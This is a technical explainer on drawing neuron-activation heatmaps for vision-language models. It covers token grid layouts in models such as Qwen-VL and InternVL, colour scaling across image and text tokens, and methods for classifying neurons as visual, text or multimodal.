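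This mistake is even easier to make with the model's successor. *MiniGPT-v2* (2023) describes joining every four adjacent tokens, which reduces the 1,024 tokens for a 448-pixel image to 256. *Window Token Concatenation for Efficient Visual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model groups the original tokens row by row, so the correct grid has 32 rows and 8 columns, although 256 tokens would also fill a 16 by 16 grid. That paper proposes joining the tokens within a rectangular window instead. With a 2 by 2 window, each joined token covers a square, and the grid keeps its original shape at half the height and width.

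### Merged patches and variable image sizes

Many newer models merge square blocks of patches into single tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3's encoder divides an 896 by 896 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, then averages fixed blocks of 16 patches to give a 16 by 16 grid of tokens. The standard recipe works on these 256 tokens, but each covers 56 by 56 pixels, so a small object may fall within one token whose single value also covers a lot of background.

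In Qwen's models, the grid also changes from image to image. Since Qwen2-VL, they have adapted the number of tokens to the size of the image and merged each 2 by 2 block of patches into one token, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) recounts. A token covers a square of 28 pixels a side in Qwen2.5-VL and 32 in Qwen3-VL. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) explains that the software first resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of this number, within limits on the total number of pixels. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ after resizing, *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of tokens as:

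$$N_{\text{Qwen2.5-VL}} = \frac{H \times W}{14 \times 14 \times 4}, \qquad N_{\text{Qwen3-VL}} = \frac{H \times W}{16 \times 16 \times 4}$$

An 896 by 896 image therefore has 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels has 15 rows of 20 tokens in Qwen3-VL. In Qwen2.5-VL it has 17 rows of 23, if the software rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 28. Token 130 is therefore in row 6 and column 10 in Qwen3-VL, near the middle of the picture's width, but in row 5 and column 15 in Qwen2.5-VL, well to the right.

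The number of tokens doesn't determine the grid's shape, since 300 tokens could be 15 rows of 20 or 12 rows of 25. Hugging Face's processor returns the grid's height and width along with the image. It counts patches before merging, so the token grid has half as many rows and columns.

Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes as adding image features from several layers of the vision encoder to corresponding layers of the language model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the features go into the language model's first three layers, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026). The added features use the same grid as the original ones, so the map's geometry doesn't change. However, a neuron in the first layer and one in the tenth have inputs based on different sets of encoder features, even at the same patch.

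This isn't true of every model with such a design. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three versions. In the original DeepStack, the later features come from crops of an enlarged picture, sampled twice as densely as the first view, so the first view's 24 by 24 grid doesn't represent all the image information that reaches the language model.

### Tiles and a thumbnail

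InternVL's models cut a large image into tiles. According to *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, the software in InternVL3 chooses an arrangement of up to 12 tiles, each 448 by 448 pixels, that is close to the image's proportions, and stretches the image to fit. If there is more than one tile, it adds a thumbnail of the whole image at the same size as a tile. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* describes the next step for the related InternVL3.5, in which the encoder produces 32 by 32 vectors and the model merges each 2 by 2 block into one, leaving 16 by 16 tokens.

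The sequence contains all 256 tokens of the first tile, then all 256 of the second, and so on, with the thumbnail last. An image split into two rows of three tiles therefore has 1,536 tile tokens and 256 thumbnail tokens. The tiles together form a grid of 32 rows and 48 columns, but a researcher can't fill this grid row by row in sequence order. Counting from zero, token 600 is number 88 in the third tile, because 600 = 2 × 256 + 88. Within that tile, it is in row 5 and column 8. The third tile is at the top right, so the token belongs in row 5 and column 40 of the whole grid. Filling the grid row by row would put it in row 12 and column 24, halfway across the picture.

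The researcher should therefore arrange each tile's activations in a separate 16 by 16 grid and join the grids. Stretching the joined map to the photograph's original proportions is correct here because the software neither cropped nor padded the photograph.

The encoder processes each tile separately, so a dog that crosses a tile border is split between two inputs. A neuron's values can therefore jump at the border, and interpolating across the joined grid would hide the jump.

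The thumbnail gives every part of the picture a second value. A neuron might respond to a face in the thumbnail but not in the tiles, where the face is larger and cut in two. Averaging the two maps would hide this, so it is better to draw them separately. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* leaves out the thumbnail's tokens when it selects the tokens for a region of an image.

If fine detail doesn't matter, limiting the model to a single tile avoids these problems. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* uses a single tile because its images are small. Xu and colleagues also analysed InternVL 2.5, an earlier version, but don't describe how they arranged its tiles.

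### Tokens without a place in the picture

Pan and colleagues also studied InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 but drew no maps for them. They explain that neither model's number of image tokens has a whole-number square root, so they can't arrange the values in a square. InstructBLIP, for example, has 32 image tokens, which a module called a Q-Former condenses from the encoder's 256 vectors.

This reason is incomplete because a map requires each token to correspond to known patches, as Sato and Takagi point out. The 300 tokens in the Qwen3-VL example can be mapped even though 300 has no whole-number square root. A square grid is wrong for MiniGPT-4's 64 tokens, despite the whole-number root. In a Q-Former, each output token starts from a learned query vector that collects information from all the patches through attention, so the token has no position of its own in the picture. An InstructBLIP with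 36 query tokens would therefore have no meaningful 6 by 6 map either.

A researcher can still plot the activations of InstructBLIP's language-model neurons at the 32 tokens as a bar chart. One could also spread each value over the patches in proportion to the Q-Former's attention weights. The resulting picture would depend on those weights as well as on the neuron, so it would be partly an attention map.

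Sato and Takagi restrict heatmaps to models with an MLP projector, counting a single linear layer as one. Gemma 3 qualifies because it averages patches and then applies a linear projection. Each of its image tokens comes from a known square of the picture.

### Cross-attention models

The language models of Flamingo and Llama-3.2-Vision have no image tokens, so a researcher can map their neuron activations onto the words but not onto the picture. The cross-attention weights correspond to parts of the image, but a heatmap of them shows attention rather than neuron activations.

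T5Gemma 2 has a language encoder and decoder, and according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, the image tokens enter the encoder. Maps are therefore possible for the encoder's neurons but not for the decoder's, because the decoder receives the encoder's output through attention. The encoder has no causal mask, so even a question placed after the image can change the activations at the image tokens.

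### Discrete image tokens

Some models, such as Meta's Chameleon, convert an image into entries from a fixed list, much as a text tokenizer converts a sentence into vocabulary entries. A separate network, the image tokenizer, turns the image into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the closest entry on the list. The language model then receives these entries as ordinary tokens.

The method works here if the tokenizer produces one token per grid cell in a known order. For example, a 512 by 512 pixel image with 1,024 tokens in row order has a 32 by 32 grid, and each cell is 16 pixels wide. Any tokens that mark the start or end of the image or a row have to be removed first. Some newer tokenizers compress the whole picture into a short list of tokens with no spatial order, so these tokens, like InstructBLIP's, can't be mapped onto the picture.

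| Design | Example | Arrangement of the image tokens | Is a map possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per patch | LLaVA 1.5 | 24 by 24 | Yes |
| Patches averaged in squares | Gemma 3 | 16 by 16 | Yes, but coarse |
| Four patches in a row joined | MiniGPT-4 | 16 rows, 4 columns | Yes, but not with a square grid |
| 2 by 2 merging, variable size | Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL | Different for each image | Yes, with the grid size from the processor |
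| Tiles and a thumbnail | InternVL3 | 16 by 16 in each tile | Yes, after joining the tiles; the thumbnail needs its own map |
| Learned queries | InstructBLIP | None | No |
| Cross-attention to the image | Flamingo, Llama-3.2-Vision | No image tokens in the language model | No |
| Language encoder and decoder | T5Gemma 2 | 16 by 16, in the encoder only | Only for the encoder's neurons |
| Discrete image tokens | Chameleon | Depends on the tokenizer | Yes, if each token stands for a known grid cell |

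## How are words coloured, and can words and image patches share one scale?

Software prints the text and colours the background of each token according to its activation, so text needs no grid. Choosing the colour scale is harder. If a neuron's activation peaks at 10 on a word but only 1.5 on the image, the strongest patches look almost blank on a scale shared with the text and bright on a scale of their own.

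### Coloured text

Researchers coloured text this way before they studied neurons that also process images. For *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues built a viewer for the neurons of GPT-2, an early text-only model from OpenAI. The viewer shows excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with stronger colour where the activation is higher. OpenAI also released data on all 307,200 neurons. Xu and colleagues colour their doughnut text in the same style.

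Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe each neuron, so they also needed a version of the activations that it could read. The research group EleutherAI describes the format as a list with one token per line, followed by a tab and the token's activation. EleutherAI's own tool instead puts marks around the most active tokens, and can mark only those whose activation is above a chosen share of the excerpt's highest. The marks are easy to read, but they don't show how far above the threshold a token's activation was.

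### Word pieces

In the doughnut text, Xu and colleagues colour each word piece separately, so "d ough n uts" can have four shades. Each line break appears as a code in angle brackets.

A figure is easier to read when it colours whole words, but then one colour has to represent several activations. Suppose the four pieces of "doughnuts" have activations of 0, 1, 4 and 9. The word would look much more active if coloured by their maximum, 9, than by their mean, 3.5.

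The causal mask creates a problem for the mean. At "d", the model has not yet received the rest of the word, so nothing there would activate a neuron that responds to doughnuts unless the picture or the earlier text already points to them. The mean therefore lowers the scores of words that the tokenizer splits, while a word with its own vocabulary entry keeps its full value. Tokenizers also split words differently, so means from two models are hard to compare.

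The maximum avoids most of this, but it hides which piece was active, and a word with more pieces has more chances of a high value. For a map of a single neuron, colouring the individual pieces is usually best. Counts of active tokens need similar care, because a single "doughnuts" can raise the count by as much as four. Xu and colleagues use such counts to sort neurons into classes.

### The 0 to 10 scale

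Xu and colleagues took over a scale from Bills and colleagues that runs from 0 to 10. It sets negative activations to 0 and the neuron's maximum to 10:

$$s = 10 \cdot \frac{\max(a, 0)}{a_{\max}}$$

They then turn the scores into whole numbers, without saying how they round. If they round to the nearest whole number, every activation below 5% of the maximum becomes 0. Whole numbers suit a list that a language model reads, but a figure can use the unrounded scores.

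Clipping negative values at 0 did little harm in GPT-2, because its MLP blocks have the plain form with GELU, which never falls below about −0.17. In LLaVA 1.5, clipping also does little harm to gate outputs, but it can hide large negative products. If a neuron's products range from −12 to 3, for example, the scale gives the 3 a score of 10 and the −12 the same score as a token where the neuron is off. The token where the neuron adds or subtracts the largest multiple of its output vector would then have no colour.

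A two-colour scale solves this. It is white at zero and extends equally far in both directions, here to 12 and −12.

The scores also don't allow comparisons between neurons. A neuron whose activation never exceeds 0.5 and one whose activation reaches 50 both have a maximum score of 10. Using raw activations only partly fixes this, because a neuron's contribution to the residual stream also depends on the length of its output vector.

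### Scaling by neuron, image or modality

Suppose a neuron reaches 10 at one text token and 5 at the most active of the other words. On the patches of a doughnut photograph it reaches 1.5, its highest value on any picture. On a photograph of a street it never exceeds 0.1. The scores then depend on which value the software sets to 10:

| Value set to 10 | Doughnut patches (1.5) | Street patches (0.1) | Next most active word (5) |
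|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's maximum (10) | 1.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Neuron's maximum without that one token (5) | 3 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Maximum for each modality (1.5 for patches, 10 for text) | 10 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Each image's own maximum (1.5 and 0.1) | 10 | 10 | not on this scale |

Xu and colleagues scale scores by the neuron's maximum and print the highest image-token and text-token scores above each example map. This makes patches and words comparable, but a single token can change all the other scores. In the example, leaving out one text token raises the score of the doughnut patches from 1.5 to 3. Xu and colleagues count an image token as highly active if its score is above 2, so leaving out that text token would change whether the doughnut patches count as highly active.

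Scaling each image to its own maximum is the most misleading choice for comparing pictures. Every picture gets a bright spot, even if the neuron barely responds to it. The street's brightest patch looks as bright as the doughnuts, though its activation is 15 times lower. EleutherAI's threshold works the same way for text, since every excerpt has a token at 100% of its own maximum. This scaling is still useful for seeing where a weak response lies within one picture, provided the figure gives the maximum as a number.

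A separate scale for each modality keeps pictures comparable with each other and makes their weak patterns visible. However, the patches at 1.5 then look as strong as the text token at 10, so the neuron appears to respond equally to both. Separating the modalities makes sense for other purposes, such as when *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* replaces a layer's output with a separate average for each kind of token. But a figure meant to show a neuron responding to both images and text needs one scale, or at least the two raw maxima.

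### Longer vectors at image tokens

Separate scales would be easier to justify if image tokens produced larger activations simply because their vectors are longer. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) combined three language models with three vision encoders and trained only the projector between them. In all nine combinations, image tokens had longer vectors in the residual stream than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100. With Llama 3 and Qwen2, some image token vectors had lengths above 100,000, while the maximum with OLMo was about 1,000. In the longest vectors, nearly all of the roughly 4,000 values were larger than usual, not just a few.

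The language models in that experiment stayed frozen, so the factor may differ in LLaVA 1.5, whose language model was also trained on images. Training can also change the vectors of the template's tokens. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) compares the vocabulary vectors of Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL. The longest vector in Qwen2, the text-only model, has length 1.03. In Qwen2-VL, the markers that open and close an image have lengths 2.46 and 2.33, and the next longest vector is about 1.0. *OScaR* (2026) also shows differences between image and text tokens inside the attention blocks, in the vectors that determine where attention goes and what it collects.

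None of these lengths goes directly into a neuron's activation, because the model normalises each token's vector before the MLP block. Llama models use RMSNorm, which gives every vector the same length. If $d$ is the number of channels (the coordinates of the residual stream), and the learned scale factor for each channel is counted as part of the neuron's weights, then:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{r}'}{\lVert \mathbf{r}' \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \sqrt{d}\;\lVert \mathbf{w}^{\text{gate}}_j \rVert \cos\!\left(\mathbf{w}^{\text{gate}}_j, \mathbf{r}'\right)$$

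The smaller LLaVA 1.5 has 4,096 channels, so every normalised vector has a length of 64. If a patch's vector is 100 times as long as a word's before normalisation but points in the same direction, the neuron has the same activation at both. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the activations at image tokens by 100 to correct for length. A neuron's typical activation may still differ between patches and words because their vectors point in different directions, but this difference has to be measured from the activations.

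Length can have an indirect effect, because each block adds its output to the vector before normalisation, and the same output changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. This may partly explain why, as Krojer and colleagues also found, the cosine similarity between a text token's vector and its starting vector often falls below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image tokens it often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers. When it does, neurons in those layers receive much the same input at a patch as neurons near the start.

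### Very large activations at the first token and at punctuation

A few text tokens distort a shared scale. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. These values occurred in only two channels, 1415 and 2533, and at only two positions, the first token and the first full stop or line break. In some other models they also occur at commas and words such as "and" or "of". GPT-2 has them at the first token, so the problem is older than vision-language models.

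The large values hardly depend on the input, but the model relies on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2, its predictions collapsed, but replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing.

These are values in the residual stream, not neuron activations, but neurons produce them. *House of Cards* (2024) traced them to the intermediate state of an early MLP block, which is the list of neuron activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how they arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). In the MLP block of Llama 2's second layer, certain neurons have gate and up weights that point in almost the same direction. When a token's vector also points that way, both branches are large and the neuron multiplies them, so its activation grows with the square of the match. Unusually large output weights then write the result into the two channels.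 Almost any token sets this off when it comes first, as 99.65% of the vocabulary entries they tested in Llama 2 did. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every prompt, which turns its vector towards the direction those neurons' weights share.

A map of one of these neurons is almost useless if the first token sets the scale. For example, if the neuron had a hypothetical activation of 1,000 on that token, an activation of 5 on a patch would get a score of 0.05.

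In later layers, normalisation prevents such extreme inputs but makes the vectors of the affected tokens nearly identical. With the average values that Sun, Chen and colleagues report for Llama 2, 2,557 and −1,507, RMSNorm would turn the token's vector into roughly 55 in one channel, −32 in the other and nearly 0 in the remaining 4,094. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirm that the normalised vectors of such tokens have cosine similarities close to 1. A later neuron's activation at the first token therefore depends mainly on its weights for those two channels, and is about the same for every photograph and text. If that is the neuron's highest activation, it sets the scale for all maps. It also makes the choice of top examples close to arbitrary, because every sample reaches nearly the same maximum at a token unrelated to its content.

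How large the values become depends on the model's design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The largest value was 3,818 in the usual design, which normalises only a block's input, and 520 when the block's output was normalised too. The model with the extra normalisation also predicted text slightly better. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the MLP block generates the large values and that the normalisation before it regulates their size.

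Vision-language models inherit the effect. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 of these models, all built on text models known to have it. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 has its large values in channels 1415 and 2533, as Llama 2 does. Some image tokens also develop large values in ten of the 25 models, but not in LLaVA 1.5.

The prompt template affects where the large values appear. *House of Cards* found them in Mistral-7B at the first full stop, but they moved to the start-of-sequence marker when one came first. In LLaVA 1.5's usual template, the first line break comes directly after the image. If the model behaves like Llama 2, that line break would have large values too, though it doesn't describe the picture and most figures leave it out. The coloured doughnut text begins with the description, so a reader can't tell whether a template token outside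 the figure set the colour scale.

### Leaving tokens out of the maximum

The simplest remedy is to calculate the maximum without the start marker, the template's labels and line breaks, the image markers and any padding. Punctuation inside the text is harder to handle. The first full stop may have a large activation for the reasons above, but some neurons do respond to punctuation or sentence boundaries, and Xu and colleagues show one that is active on the first word of every sentence. It is safer to leave the first full stop in the text, colour it grey and print its activation as a number. If excluding it barely changes the maximum, it can be included or excluded for that neuron.

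Some software assigns a score of 10 to a high percentile instead of to the maximum, and caps higher values at 10. This works only if the percentile is low enough. In samples of 676 tokens, the first token makes up 0.15% of all values. If a neuron is always most active there, the 99.9th percentile still falls among the first-token values, but the 99.5th is below them.

### What a figure should state

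Even with a shared scale, patches and words can be hard to compare by eye. In the doughnut map, a score of 5 shows as a half-transparent mask on the photograph and as medium green on a word. Using the same colours for both, with one colour bar marked in raw activations, lets readers compare them directly. If the photograph needs a transparent mask to stay recognisable, the figure needs a separate bar for the mask.

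The caption can give the remaining choices in a few lines. For the neuron in the table, if the text token that reached 10 was the start marker, it might read:

> Colours show the product of the gate output and the up value for neuron 500 of layer 10 in LLaVA 1.5 (7B). Patches and words share one scale, from 0 to 5. The upper limit is the neuron's maximum over 23,000 image-text pairs, excluding template tokens, padding and the start marker (whose value is 10 in this sample). The highest value here is 1.5 on patches and 5 on words. Negative values appear as 0; the lowest is −0.4. Words are shown as the model's own tokens.

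## Which neurons respond to images, to text or to both?

When activations over patches and words are on the same scale, a researcher can count the patches and words that activate each neuron and classify it as visual, text or multimodal. Xu and colleagues did this for every neuron in LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL 2.5, and about 69% of the neurons in each model had no clear type. This result depends heavily on the thresholds they chose. Other studies summarise the activations with different scores and find specialised neurons in partly different layers.

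### Three meanings of "multimodal neuron"

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "multimodal neurons" for neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. One of them responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". The image encoder receives the word as pixels, not as text tokens.

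Schwettmann and colleagues, and later Pan and colleagues, used the term "multimodal neuron" for neurons in a language model that help turn visual input into a related output word. Such a neuron might be active on the patches that show a dog and raise the score of the word "dog". It doesn't have to be active on any word in the input.

Xu and colleagues define a multimodal neuron as one that is highly active at both image tokens and text tokens, regardless of what it adds to the output. They count active tokens but don't compare what those tokens show or mean. A neuron that responds to doughnuts in pictures and to full stops in text would therefore count as multimodal, though few people would say it represents a concept across modalities. The dog neuron would be a visual neuron if it were active only on patches. The rest of this section uses their definition of "multimodal neuron".

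### Sorting neurons by their active tokens

Xu and colleagues use the scores from 0 to 10 to assign each of a neuron's 50 top samples to one of four classes:

| | More than 2 text tokens score above 3 | 2 or fewer do |
|---|---|---|
| **More than 4 image tokens score above 2** | multimodal | visual |
| **4 or fewer do** | text | unknown |

The share of the 50 samples in a class is the neuron's probability for that class:

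$$p_{\text{class}} = \frac{\text{number of top samples in the class}}{50}$$

Suppose a neuron has 20 visual, 5 text, 15 multimodal and 10 unknown samples. Its probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Visual is the most common class, but its probability is far below the 80% threshold that Xu and colleagues use for a confident type. At least 41 of the 50 samples would have to be in the same class to exceed that threshold.

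The table gives the share of neurons above 80% in each class, with approximate numbers calculated from the models' totals:

| Type | LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | InternVL 2.5 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% (19,000) | 8.6% (39,500) |
| Text | 14.2% (50,000) | 5.6% (25,700) |
| Multimodal | 5.5% (19,400) | 3.5% (16,100) |
| Unknown | 5.7% (20,100) | 12.8% (58,700) |
| No class above 80% | 69.2% (243,800) | 69.5% (318,800) |

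These figures come from the February 2025 preprint. Xu and colleagues revised the paper in September, and the revised version lists ACM Multimedia 2025 as its venue, so the published figures may differ.

A neuron without a confident type can still have a clear preference. For example, a neuron with 39 visual samples and 11 multimodal ones is highly active on the image in all 50, but its highest probability is 78%. The 69% therefore includes neurons that always respond to images and sometimes to text, as well as neurons with no pattern.

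An unknown neuron has few highly active image or text tokens in most of its top samples, but it may be very selective. For example, a neuron that responds to a single one-token word appearing once in each description scores 10 on that token and close to 0 on all others. One active token is too few for the text class, so the sample counts as unknown. A neuron whose maximum falls on the start marker can also be classed as unknown, because its other scores are then close to 0. Pruning experiments can test whether the model needs its unknown neurons.

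### What the thresholds decide

A neuron counts as responding to a picture if at least five image tokens score above 2, and to a description if at least three text tokens score above 3. Five tokens are 0.9% of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA 1.5, while three are 3% of a 100-token description. Requiring more tokens for pictures therefore only partly offsets the larger number of tokens they have.

For example, suppose a neuron's activity doesn't depend on its input, and it is highly active at a random 1% of all tokens. With 100 text tokens per sample, it would meet the image criterion in 68% of samples and the text criterion in 8%. About 63% of its samples would be visual and under 3% would be text, so the 80% rule would keep it out of the visual class. But if it were highly active at 1.5% of tokens and the descriptions were 60 tokens long, 88% of its samples would be visual, and it would count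 as a visual neuron despite having no preference for images.

Real neurons are often active on groups of neighbouring patches, so these percentages are only a rough guide. A researcher could measure the bias directly by shuffling each sample's scores across all its tokens and classifying the neuron again. If the neuron is still classified as visual, its type reflects the number of image tokens more than what the neuron responds to.

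The number of image tokens also complicates the comparison between InternVL 2.5 and LLaVA 1.5. Five tokens are 0.3% of a picture's image tokens if InternVL splits it into six tiles and adds a thumbnail, but 2% if it uses a single tile. InternVL 2.5 has a larger share of visual neurons than LLaVA 1.5 and a much smaller share of text neurons, which may reflect how the models work, how many image tokens they received, or both.

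The dataset also affects which type a neuron is assigned. In every sample, the picture and the text are about the same things, and if the picture comes first, attention carries information from it to the words. A neuron that is active on both the doughnuts in the picture and the word "doughnuts" might not respond to the word alone. Running the text without the picture, or with an unrelated picture, would show whether it does.

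The dataset also contains little or no program code, mathematics or French. A neuron that responds mainly to Python code still has 50 top samples in this dataset, and its highest activation among the descriptions still scores 10, however weak that activation is. The neuron's type might therefore be based on activations that are tiny compared with its response to code.

### One score for hundreds of tokens

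Other studies skip the token counts and reduce a neuron's activations to a single score for each kind of input. The simplest scores are the mean, the maximum and the frequency, which is the share of tokens where the activation is above zero. For a set of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_t, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_t a_t, \qquad \text{frequency} = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } a_t > 0}{T}$$

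The choice can reverse the order of neurons. Here are three made-up neurons on one picture in LLaVA 1.5, assuming that none of them is more active on any other input:

| Neuron | Activations at the 576 image tokens | Frequency | Mean | Maximum | Meets the image criterion of Xu and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 on six patches, −0.1 elsewhere | 1% | 0.005 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 0.2 everywhere | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
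| C | 50 on one patch, −0.1 elsewhere | 0.2% | −0.013 | 50 | No |

Neuron A would make a good neuron map because it responds clearly to one small object, but it doesn't rank first on any of the three scores. Neuron B, which is weakly active everywhere, ranks first by frequency and mean, and neuron C ranks first by maximum because of a single high value that might come from an outlier token.

In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared such scores on Qwen2-VL. They calculated each score separately for image tokens, text tokens and special tokens such as image markers, and included two more scores that weight activations by attention. They then set the highest-scoring 2% of neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy. They tried four ways of spreading the 2% over layers and modalities.

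Accuracy stayed at about 0.90 when random neurons were removed. It was 0.88 or 0.89 when the neurons were chosen by frequency, so frequency was hardly better than chance at finding neurons that affect accuracy. Choosing by the mean gave 0.85 to 0.89, and choosing by the maximum gave 0.66 to 0.85. An equal mix of mean and maximum gave 0.81 to 0.83 with three of the four ways of spreading the neurons, and 0.17 with the fourth, which placed no limits on layers or modalities. Removing neurons chosen by an equal mix of all five scores had almost no effect.

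The drop to 0.17 may reflect general damage to the model rather than a success for that combination. A search for the highest means and maxima, with no limit on the number of neurons or their layer, could easily include the few early neurons that produce the very large values at the first token. Removing them would damage the model on any input, with or without an image. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages instead of zero would help to separate the two explanations.

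Huang and colleagues call the selected neurons modality-specific, but "important for a modality" would be a better description, because their method selects neurons with high scores within a modality and doesn't require low scores in the others. A neuron that is very active on both patches and words can be selected for both modalities. They give such overlaps as the reason the final number of neurons can be lower than planned.

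The choice of neurons also depends on the input data. Huang and colleagues chose neurons using one or more of four datasets, and the model's average score over the same four tasks fell from 0.56 to between 0.51 and 0.24, depending on the datasets used. The score fell most when they combined a video question dataset with a text-only exam. With all four datasets, it fell to 0.46.

### From active to specialised

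To find neurons that prefer one kind of input, a researcher has to compare scores between kinds. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, did this for five image domains: everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving and remote sensing (aerial or satellite pictures). They studied LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA 1.5, and InstructBLIP. In LLaVA-NeXT, they processed about 20 million tokens per domain and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. They divided each neuron's five frequencies by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

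$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} q_i \ln q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\text{frequency in domain } i}{\text{sum of the five frequencies}}$$

If a neuron is active equally often in all five domains, $H = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If it is active on 10% of tokens in medicine and 0.1% in each of the other domains, $H$ is about 0.22. Huo and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in each part of the model, and assigned each one to every domain where its frequency exceeded a threshold.

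In one count, LLaVA-NeXT's language model had 2,120 neurons for remote sensing, 1,536 for driving, 915 for medicine, 683 for everyday scenes and 423 for documents. These add up to 5,677, but the counted neurons make up only 1% of the language model's neurons, or about 3,500, so many belong to more than one domain.

Entropy can be misleading for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active at a handful of tokens in one domain and never in the others, its entropy is zero, the lowest possible, even if those few tokens were a coincidence. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) therefore required a minimum frequency of activation before they used entropy. They looked for neurons that prefer questions about one of 25 cultures, such as "on which occasion do people eat the food in this picture?" They kept all questions in English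 to avoid finding neurons that prefer a particular language instead, and recorded activations only on questions that the model answered correctly.

Zhao and colleagues tested entropy against three other scores:

- the frequency in the culture itself;
- the difference between that frequency and the average over all cultures;
- the margin, which is the difference between the neuron's highest frequency and its second highest.

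Suppose a neuron is active at 12% of tokens for Egypt, 11.5% for Ethiopia and 2% for each of the other 23 cultures. The neuron barely distinguishes Egypt from Ethiopia, so its margin is only 0.5 percentage points. Comparing its frequency for Egypt with the average would make it look like a neuron for Egypt, because the difference is about 9 points.

For each score, Zhao and colleagues set the top 1% of neurons for a culture to zero. They measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on new questions about that culture and about the others:

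| Score | Qwen2.5-VL: same culture | Qwen2.5-VL: other cultures | LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral): same culture | LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral): other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | +0.96 | +1.07 | −2.50 | −2.74 |
| Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| Difference from average | −4.64 | −1.31 | −1.46 | −0.53 |
| Margin | −5.52 | −0.64 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the neurons selected by margin mostly lowered accuracy on questions about one culture, which is good evidence that some specialisation exists. A third model, Pangea, gave similar results. Selecting neurons by entropy failed in both models in the table. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing the neurons selected by entropy lowered accuracy equally for every culture, so the model uses these neurons but they aren't specific to one culture. None of the scores identified strongly specialised neurons in LLaVA-NeXT.

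This casts some doubt on the domain neurons in *MMNeuron*, since Huo and colleagues selected them by entropy. Their own removal test adds to the doubt. When they removed the language model's domain-specific neurons, LLaVA-NeXT's score fell from 42.5 to 41.0 on remote sensing and from 59.2 to 59.0 on documents, and rose from 20.6 to 24.2 on driving. Huo and colleagues take the small effects to mean that the model doesn't make full use of domain-specific information, but they could also mean that selecting by entropy found the wrong neurons.

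### What frequency leaves out

Huo and colleagues count how often an activation is above zero, as do Zhao and colleagues, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10. Zhao and colleagues record the gate output, so their count leaves out the up value, as does the count by Fan and colleagues.

Both studies also pool image and text tokens. With 576 image tokens and a 60-token question, a neuron active at every word and no patch has a frequency of about 9%, and so does one active at a tenth of the patches and no word. Xu and colleagues would call the first a text neuron and the second a visual neuron. A "driving neuron" could respond to roads in the picture or to the wording of the questions in the driving dataset.

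Wu and colleagues also use activation frequencies for the experts in their converted models. They associate frequently active experts with basic functions such as logic, and rarely active ones with specific subject areas. A high frequency may therefore indicate a general rather than a specialised unit, which would fit the poor results of raw frequency in the other two studies.

### Do the studies find the same neurons?

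The published results don't show which neurons respond to images, to text or to both. The studies look for different kinds of specialisation, mostly in different models, where neurons with the same number don't correspond. The most promising pair to compare is LLaVA 1.5 and the version of LLaVA-NeXT that Huo and colleagues used, because both have a language model based on Vicuna. If fine-tuning left most neurons with similar roles, a researcher could check how many of the remote-sensing neurons in one are visual neurons in the other.

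A cleaner test would be to calculate all the scores from one set of recordings and count how many of the selected neurons they have in common. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would share about 1% of their members, so an overlap of 30% would be substantial even though most of the selected neurons would differ.

The layers are easier to compare, because studies report them as a share of the model's depth or by number:

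| Study | Looks for | Models | Where most of the selected neurons are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Modalities | Qwen2-VL, Qwen2-Audio | Early layers, with a few in the last ones |
| Huo and colleagues | Image domains | LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP | Rising to a peak before or around the middle, then a sharp drop and another rise near the output |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cultures | Qwen2.5-VL (28 layers) | The first layer and layers 6 to 8, counted from 0 |

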